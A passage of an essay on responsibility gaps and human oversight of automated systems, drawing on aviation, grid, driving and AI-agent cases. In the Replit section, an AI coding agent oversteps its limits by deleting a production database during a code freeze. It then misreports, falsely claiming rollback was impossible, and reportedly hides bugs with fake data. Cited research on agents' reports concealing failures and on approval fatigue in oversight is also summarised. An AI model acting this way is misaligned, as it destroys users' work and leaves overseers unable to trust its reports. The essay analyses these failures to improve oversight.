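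Himmelreich's reply works well for Monday night. Whoever gave the agent permission to change alarms, knowing that its behaviour was hard to predict, took a risk with other people's water, and "I couldn't have predicted this exact change" is a weak defence. Simpson and Müller seem right about the remaining cases, in which everyone took proper care. Neither reply removes a more ordinary problem. An engineer, a manager and a supplier may each have made a small and fairly understandable mistake, so that no one of them deserves blame in proportion to the harm. That can happen in any large organisation, but a machine that nobody fully understands makes it easier for each of them to blame the others.

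### Control that leads back to a person

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent the gap by design. They defined "meaningful human control", a slogan that people in the debate over autonomous weapons had been using without agreeing on what it meant. Their definition has two conditions, which they adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will.

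The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If the plant has a chlorine alarm to keep people from being poisoned, an agent that silences the alarm because it trips often is not responding to that reason. The *tracing* condition requires that one can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

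Neither condition requires a human to approve decisions or be in the loop. A well-designed lift tracks its users' reasons without an operator. But a controller who approves every request may give the plant no meaningful control, because her approvals don't make the agent respond to reasons and she doesn't understand it well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

This standard is demanding and hard to measure. Engineers can test whether an agent reacts to a second sensor, but "the relevant moral reasons" of a whole design team may conflict. The tracing condition requires someone who actually understands the agent, but an organisation may be tempted simply to nominate someone. A plant could send its controller on a course, have her sign a form saying that she understands the agent, and claim to have satisfied the condition even if she doesn't understand it.

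### The person nearest the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens when organisations and newspapers blame the wrong person for an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, and in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone intending to scapegoat the operator, as a result of how people build a system and how the press reports its failures.

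Elish developed the concept from earlier work with Tim Hwang on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. That work showed that control had passed to machines while responsibility stayed with pilots. She then compared two accidents with the reporting on them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from a misleading reading elsewhere and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "Primarily on Human Error". The official inquiry described deep problems in how the plant was run, but it still contrasted good equipment with human failure in the opening pages of its report.

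Elish's other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up into a stall. At extreme angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned much further down that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish also found a reason for this focus on the pilots in the certification rules. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

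Elish tested the idea of moral crumple zones against a case that doesn't fit it. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident, while journalists and officials are still looking for an explanation.

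Two accidents and a counterexample can't show how common this is, and Elish writes about public perceptions of blame in America, not legal liability. The concept also describes blame that falls on the wrong person, or too heavily on one person, so to apply it we must already know how much blame the operator deserves. The pilots of Flight 447, for example, did make a basic flying error. The concept is a reminder to ask who else had control, but we still need the two conditions in the first premise to decide who deserves blame.

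### Tempe, March 2018

An Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel, on the loop, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The case is hard because the operator and the company had both failed badly.

The federal accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It detected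 the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that second it still would not brake hard, because Uber had limited hard braking to cases where it could prevent a crash altogether.

The operator was looking down. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip, and it streamed a television show throughout. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking toward it, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's own tablet, but the tablet's data showed she hadn't touched it.

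NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the collision. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. The operator needed to respond instantly only because she had not been watching, so she had enough control. She didn't know that a pedestrian was there, but her ignorance was of the kind Smith described, and the benighting act was starting the television show. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and had trained its operators on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road, so she can hardly have thought that the show was harmless. The second premise is therefore false of her, and the defence fails.

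Uber had meanwhile removed several safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. The car was a Volvo that came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, and Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems active, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference by changing its radar's frequency.

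Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. Before then, one person watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. Afterwards, a single operator did both jobs. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise, a competitor, used two people in each car. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would surely have noticed that a television show was playing.

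A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed such recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and had dismissed nine and retrained nine. It therefore had good reason to know that operators used their phones, and it had full control over whether to check. Under the first premise, the managers who made these decisions are at least as open to blame as the operator.

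Some would go further and say that Uber's fault cancels the operator's. Research on people who monitor automation consistently finds that "humans are very poor at this task", in the investigators' words, and that they get worse as the machine gets more reliable. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had given her a job that most people would eventually do badly, so perhaps it can't blame her for doing so. This would be a strong defence for an operator whose mind had wandered, but it is weaker for one who had chosen to watch something else. The investigators blur this difference when they call her distraction both deliberate and "a typical effect of automation complacency". I think both can be true, because the company should have foreseen that some operators would do this, and each operator could still have refrained.

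The argument also doesn't require blame to add up to a fixed total. If two people both fail to shut a gate they should have shut, both are to blame for the escaped horse, and neither is less to blame because the other was careless. Similarly, Uber's failures make its managers blameworthy without making the operator much less so.

The NTSB does not assign fault, and by law its reports can't be used as evidence in a civil claim for damages, but a reader could easily mistake the order of factors in its statement of probable cause for a ranking of guilt. The statement begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road. It then lists Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

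Prosecutors charged only one of them. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019. Arizona charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The conviction may become a misdemeanour if she completes probation. Before the final accident report, Elish had used the case as a likely example of a moral crumple zone. The evidence about the television show weakens the example, because Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But the concept still fits how everybody else was treated, since the people who switched off the brakes and removed the second operator never faced a charge.

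### How people divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues cite the prosecutor's decision as one sign of a wider pattern. They ran five studies using invented crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a backup to correct the main driver's errors, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants in the first three studies rated, on 100-point scales, how blameworthy each was and how far each had caused the death.

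When the main driver was steering safely and the backup wrongly intervened, participants blamed the backup, whether human or machine. When the main driver erred and the backup failed to step in, as in Tempe, the 786 participants in the first study blamed the human more, rating the human about 17 points higher than the machine. They did so because they blamed the machine less when it had a human partner, not because they were especially harsh on humans. A machine main driver scored 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although the car behaved identically in both stories. In the second study, an unsupervised fully automated car scored about 76, compared with 60 for one with a human backup.

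The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The gap between human and machine was again about 17 points in the second study, but under 4 in the third, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The last two studies presented the crash as a realistic news article. The gap was about 11 points among 375 people from an online work platform, and 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Both studies used the same articles, so the difference probably comes from who took part. A bias of 2.6 points out of 100 would probably not decide a trial by itself. Awad and colleagues still worry that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly, and recommend national safety rules for shared-control cars instead of leaving the standard to the courts.

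Their participants judged other people, but Faas and colleagues asked overseers to judge themselves. Each of 274 people watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always displayed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject all the options, which they did in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The last drone always crashed, and everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer had been.

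People with a single available action felt clearly less responsible for the crash than the other three groups, and felt that they had done less to cause it and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer didn't change with the number of options, and ratings of the system differed only between the one-option and six-option groups. The responsibility that the single-option group gave up therefore did not clearly go to anyone else, which looks like a small responsibility gap in the participants' minds. Restricting the options improved performance only in the single-option group, which had no real choice.

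Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against pseudo-choices, which look like options but can't prevent the harm. Their own last trial contained some, because every available action led to a crash. Participants with six options were no more able to save the drone than participants with one, but they still felt more responsible for losing it. These were volunteers with no real drone at stake, and a working controller might judge herself differently. But the result suggests that an officer's guilt after an accident is poor evidence that she could have prevented it.

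## Officers who are not told, or are told something false

Whether ignorance excuses an officer depends largely on what she could have found out, and so on how she came to be ignorant. She may not have been told that the machine has a certain function, as happened to pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX. She may be relying on a warning that has stopped working without any sign, as grid operators in Ohio were. Or the machine may have given her a false account of what happened, as the Replit coding agent gave one user.

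All of them lost what psychologists call *situation awareness*. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as perceiving and comprehending the relevant state of one's surroundings. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition is now standard, adds a third part, projecting what will happen next. The waterworks controller has situation awareness if she sees the chlorine reading climb, realises that a pump is overdosing, and can roughly predict how much chlorine will be in the town's water by morning. Each part depends on the one before it. If she sees the reading but mistakes it for a sensor fault, she won't expect the chlorine in the water to rise.

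### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of a much older aircraft, with larger engines in a different position that made it less stable in certain flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Fortune (2020) describes its purpose as making the MAX feel to pilots exactly like the previous 737. MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down.

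The aircraft has two sensors, one on each side of the body, that measure the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Too steep an angle can lead to a stall. MCAS took its reading from only one sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS lowered the nose. The pilots could raise it, but the false reading remained, so MCAS would soon lower it again.

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. The crew landed safely. The captain then listed several warnings in the maintenance log, but left out the stabiliser's movements and the switches that had stopped them.

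The next crew took off from Jakarta the following morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

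The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, concludes that Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. A 2013 internal email describes a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. A Boeing employee whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the plan. In 2016 an employee in that role raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but didn't pass them to the FAA.

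Boeing also knew how hard the fault was to handle. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the test result with the FAA or its customers, and the law didn't require it to.

Besides being unaware of one function, the pilots could wrongly assume that another was working. Boeing had certified the aircraft with a standard alert that was supposed to appear when the two sensors disagreed. The alert didn't work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

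The crew of flight 610 could still have found the remedy without knowing the cause. The nose was visibly dropping, pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, and the third pilot on the earlier flight had worked out what to do. This is the best argument for blaming the crew, but their task was harder than that of the third pilot, who wasn't handling the controls. They had to diagnose the fault while holding the nose up amid several other warnings, and there was nothing about the switches in the maintenance log.

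The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts most of the blame for the crashes on Boeing's design and secrecy and on the FAA's weak oversight. Some commentators blamed poorly trained foreign pilots, but the committee points out that both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s and the Ethiopian captain more than 5,500, though his first officer had only 207. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

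The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. It let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS that compares both sensors and doesn't activate repeatedly on the same reading. Boeing also had to fix the alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree, and pilots had to train in a simulator for an MCAS fault.

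### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Electricity grid operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on a computer to sound an alarm when something changes. At FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, the alarm program stopped one summer afternoon while the rest of the system went on collecting valid data. The operators didn't notice the failure, because the alarms were also silent when nothing was wrong.

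The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force investigated for the two governments and reconstructed what followed. In the timeline, "lines" are high-voltage transmission lines around Cleveland and Akron, and AEP is a neighbouring utility.

| Minutes after the last alarm | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14:14 | The last valid alarm reaches the control room |
| 6 | 14:20 | Terminals at outlying sites start to fail, and the system pages an IT engineer |
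| 13 | 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects |
| 18 | 14:32 | AEP phones about that line, but FirstEnergy's operator has seen nothing |
| 27 | 14:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over |
| 40 | 14:54 | The backup fails too, and IT staff start work |
| 51 | 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and fails |
| 54 | 15:08 | IT staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
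| 65 | 15:19 | AEP phones again and gets the same answer |
| 78 | 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and fails |
| 87 | 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good |
| 88 | 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 91 | 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 112 | 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails, and the blackout spreads across the north-east |

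The alarm program had stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved intact to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy could have set up the system to give a warning when the alarms stopped, but it hadn't.

The IT staff knew that both servers had failed, but they didn't tell the control room when they began work or when they finished. Their diagnostics after the restart showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. FirstEnergy said the IT staff didn't learn until 15:42 that the alarms weren't working, but the Task Force wrote that they would have known that losing both servers at once meant losing the alarms. Either way, calling the control room to ask whether alarms were coming through would have settled the question.

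The operators had many clues. Pens on the control room's paper charts were drawing flat lines. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took almost a minute. A nuclear plant rang about voltage spikes, and one operator concluded that it must be "somebody else's problem". When AEP rang the second time, FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had received no alarms and therefore saw no problem. AEP then dismissed its own correct reading as a "fluke", so the failed alarm system had now misled people at a second company.

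Nobody in the building had put the facts together. The IT staff knew the servers had failed, and the operators had reports of lost lines. Even the operators rarely told each other what callers had said. They kept separate handwritten logs, one operator sat across the hall from the others, and no wall map showed which lines were out. The alarms had failed before, so the operators had some reason to ask whether the alarms were working. By the standard for culpable ignorance, they were partly at fault for not knowing, but FirstEnergy had given them no procedure for checking.

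By the time an operator reported the problem, the only fix was to shut down and restart every computer in the system. Operators decided against it because the grid was already in a dangerous state and they would have had even less information while the computers were off. Staff did the full restart early the next morning, which fixed the problem.

Investigators blamed organisations more than individual operators. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the alarm failure to an error in about four million lines of code, but notes that the official report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the grid's reliability council, refused to accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, on the grounds that people's decisions, actions or failures to act had let the failure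 matter.

This seems right about FirstEnergy, since software will sometimes fail and the company had not planned for it. The main change that followed was to the rules. The Task Force made 46 recommendations, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the first was to replace the industry's voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory ones. Congress passed a law to do this in 2005.

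### The Replit agent, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, spent 12 days in July 2025 trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent bypassed him and deleted his production database, the live database holding real data. It then gave him a false report when he needed to decide what to do next.

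The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He soon found that this was wrong. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work", but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The sources agree that the data was recoverable and that the agent had told him it wasn't.

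This case is much less well documented than the crashes or the blackout. The evidence is mainly posts by Lemkin and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and no outside investigator has published an account.

Lemkin could have known that the agent was wrong, and he eventually found out. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature also reverses "any database changes". Masad said Replit had backups and restoring one took a single click. Lemkin also had reason to distrust the agent, which he said had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV. But a rollback also reverses a user's own edits, so someone less experienced might have believed the agent and started rebuilding the database by hand.

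It isn't clear why the agent said this. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered whether the agent had made the answer up or was unaware of the recovery options. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which points to the second explanation.

SFist (2025) quotes the agent as admitting that it had "panicked" and calling the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These phrases are poor evidence of what went wrong, though they read like a confession and much of the press coverage repeated them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. The statement about panic came from the same agent as the statement about the rollback but, unlike that statement, could not be checked by trying the rollback.

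Lemkin wrote that Replit had gone "rogue", which suggests that the software was to blame. Masad accepted responsibility on the company's behalf. He called the deletion "unacceptable", said it should never have been possible, and promised a refund and an inquiry. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a project could no longer reach the live data. It also improved the rollback system and announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

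Most of these measures limit the damage an agent can do. Masad also said that Replit would make the agent search the company's documentation. That might prevent the same false answer, but it wouldn't give the user a way to tell a false answer from a true one.

### Whether more information would have helped

Somebody should probably have told the crew of Lion Air flight 610 more. Pilots who knew that one faulty sensor could make the aircraft dive repeatedly would have had a good chance of recognising the fault and cutting the power.

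Telling pilots about MCAS was necessary, but it was no substitute for a second sensor. Boeing had described the system to airlines in November 2018, before the second crash, that of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Ethiopia's investigators found that the crew did cut power to the stabiliser. The crew then couldn't turn it back by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast. They appear to have switched the power on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. Boeing's test pilot had presumably known far more about the system than any airline pilot, and he had still reacted too slowly.

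FirstEnergy's operators, by contrast, were given plenty of accurate information and didn't believe it. They would probably have given the same reply to another call from AEP. They needed to know that their alarms had failed, because then they would no longer have treated the absence of an alarm as evidence against the callers.

The operators would have had time to act on that fact. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the grid was still secure just before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed at 15:05. The IT staff had started work on the servers 11 minutes earlier. After the line failed, industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to return the grid to a safe state, but the next line failed after 26. According to the Task Force's simulations, the operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron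 before 16:06.

They had the authority to do this, but they might not have done it in time, even with working alarms. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for cutting demand, few switches that could do it remotely, and operators who had never practised for an emergency in a simulator. AEP had better information but chose an ineffective remedy. At 15:35 its staff saw that the Star–South Canton line was overloaded and asked for a reduction in long-distance power sales. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and the line failed within seven minutes. The Task Force later calculated that the reduction would barely have helped, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. In Endsley's terms, AEP perceived the problem but misjudged what would happen next.

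More information from the Replit agent would not have helped Lemkin. Like the waterworks controller with the false calibration report, he needed a source that the agent hadn't written, such as the rollback feature itself.

The three cases differ in what the officer could have asked. The pilots of flight 610 had never heard of MCAS and had no reason to ask about it, so it was Boeing's duty to tell them. FirstEnergy's operators knew they had an alarm system and could have asked whether it was working. Lemkin asked the right question and received an answer, which he then had to doubt. Officers can be trained to test alarms and doubt reports, but they cannot make up for a function that its maker has hidden from them by being diligent on shift.

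### Too many alarms

An officer who receives a warning can still be as uninformed as one who receives none. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), a regional body that was supposed to help FirstEnergy keep its grid secure, received signals from the failed Harding–Chamberlin line on 14 August. Its operators missed them and learned of the failure only when they went through the log that evening. FirstEnergy's control room had missed the same failure because its alarms were not working.

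MISO's signals showed that circuit breakers had opened, not that a transmission line was out. An operator had to look up which line a breaker belonged to, and often had to search again to find out whether the line mattered. Clicking on the alarm brought up nothing. The Task Force also reports that MISO's software for predicting overloads showed several hundred problems at around 15:00, including some on FirstEnergy's system, but elsewhere it describes that software as effectively out of service at the time.

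If an operator needs 30 seconds to trace an alarm to the equipment behind it, 300 alarms would take two and a half hours. The grid collapsed one hour after the first line failed. The operator therefore has to choose which alarms to investigate before knowing what they mean. If most of the earlier alarms were trivial, it is sensible, and usually right, to ignore the next one.

An alarm is useful only if it sounds more often when something is wrong than when all is well. The officer learns nothing from a dead alarm or from one that sounds all the time. When too many alarms sound at once, each may still be accurate, but she can't pick out the one that matters in time to act. In 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds.

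The pilots of flight 610 had to deal with many warnings at once, while a useful one was missing. On the earlier flight to Jakarta, the same sensor had set off separate warnings about airspeed, altitude and the feel of the controls, which looked like several faults. The alert that compared the two sensors would have pointed to the common cause, but it didn't work. Indonesia's investigators thought a working alert could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor before the fatal flight.

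AI agents can cause a similar overload. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents generate plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Even if an agent reported every step accurately, its user could miss the line in which it deletes a database. A summary would be easier to read, but it might leave out the deletion.

The same problem arises with any filter on alarms. MISO monitored a list of transmission routes it considered critical, which kept the number of warnings manageable, and Harding–Chamberlin was not on the list.

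## Approval without judgement

An officer can approve a request without thinking, even when the request is short and accurate and the officer has the power to refuse it. The waterworks controller did this when she accepted the new alarm threshold without opening a truthful report. If she was unusually careless, much of the blame is hers. But if most people in her position would have done the same, the plant was wrong to rely on her signature. Research on several kinds of work suggests that many people would have.

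### Why capable people stop checking

Automation bias, or trusting a machine instead of checking, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms fell silent. They make errors of commission when they follow the machine's advice despite evidence against it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in a simulated flying task in 1999. Volunteers with a computer aid that was usually right missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even though their accurate instruments showed otherwise. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

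Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more readily if they saw its decision before forming their own view. An officer asked to sign off is almost always in this position, because they first learn of the question by reading the proposed answer.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the evidence on people who oversee algorithms and finds that training does not get rid of automation bias. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of the bias may therefore achieve little by itself.

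Automation bias can affect even the first request of a shift, whereas approval fatigue builds up over many requests. People who use AI agents also have a reason not to be strict, because they want the job finished and a refusal delays it.

Some of this inattention is reasonable. If the controller needs fifteen minutes to test a water sample by hand, checking forty requests would take ten hours, which is longer than most shifts. After thirty-nine harmless requests, she also has decent evidence that the fortieth is harmless. Skimming works for nearly all requests, but it misses the rare harmful one that the plant created the sign-off to catch.

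### Searching for something that is almost never there

Airport screeners and radiologists have a similar problem, because nearly everything they examine is harmless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reproduced it in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

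The leading explanation is that as targets become rare, people give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell a target from a harmless item stays about the same. If this carries over to sign-offs, the controller may still know what an overdosing pump looks like, but after months of harmless requests she stops reading before she reaches the line that shows the overdose.

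People miss even more at the low rates that matter for safety. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If a controller handles forty requests a night and one a year is dangerous, dangerous requests are one in 14,600, about twenty times rarer than the game's cut-off for an ultra-rare item.

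Expertise does not prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport security officers, and describes it as stubborn. Making people slow down has mostly failed to reduce it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts of trials where targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Kunar and colleagues are more hopeful about a second reader, citing experiments in which two people who searched the same images missed fewer rare targets.

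Kunar and colleagues tested whether untrained volunteers, 20 to a group, would miss fewer rare targets after signing a pledge to do their best. The pledge reduced misses when volunteers looked for letters on a screen, but not when they looked for cancers in mammograms. Perhaps a signature makes people try harder at a task that seems pointless but adds little when the task plainly matters. Stressing the medical importance of the search reduced missed cancers. So did falsely telling volunteers that they were missing about twice as many cancers as other people, but the volunteers given this feedback also raised more false alarms and became no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

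Reading a written permission request is a different task from scanning an image, so these percentages don't transfer directly. But the incentives are similar, because in both jobs "nothing wrong" is nearly always the correct answer, and the person who gives it quickly rarely hears of a mistake.

### A skill that fades with disuse

A more attentive officer can still fail if she no longer understands the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than the routine work, but she has had less practice because the machine has been doing that work. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their trade by hand,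 and that the next generation of operators would never have that experience.

Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on developers who had become mentally distant from the code they were supposed to review and had trouble finding even simple faults. The developers relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that an agent would follow its plan. Experienced people also relied too much on AI, especially just outside their speciality, for instance when a programmer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

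The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Some of it comes from developers' own reports. An early study also found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but we can infer little from that about whether a control-room operator can still diagnose a pump fault. Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on such findings, because people generally get worse at difficult things they stop doing.

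Loss of skill also needs a different remedy from inattention. An officer who has only stopped looking may recover if the next request catches her attention. But if she has forgotten, or never learned, how to tell a failing sensor from an overdosing pump, she can read every line of the request and still approve it.

### One dangerous command per tester

The AI company Anthropic ran an experiment on user approval in its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default used to ask the user before taking many of its actions. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default on several plans, so that an automated check decides most of these requests instead. It published the experiment in its announcement of the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

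A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment set up for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a study and were being evaluated, but they didn't know which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

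The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5 per cent of the time. The check's blocking rate did not change with session length.

Approval fatigue probably explains part of this drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. The early figure is arguably more worrying. About 83 per cent of testers approved a clearly dangerous command after only a few prompts, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Unlike people in a visual-search experiment, who know they are looking for something, these testers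 thought they were there to code.

Anthropic sells the product that did well, and it used the results to justify a change it was making, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The testers also weren't risking anything of their own. People might read a prompt more carefully if approving it could delete their own code, although testers who know they are being evaluated usually have some reason to be careful too.

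A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that its check blocked in the experiment. The nearest figure comes from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10 per cent of sessions included at least one blocked action. That suggests the check lets most work proceed, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

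### Single prompts and whole plans

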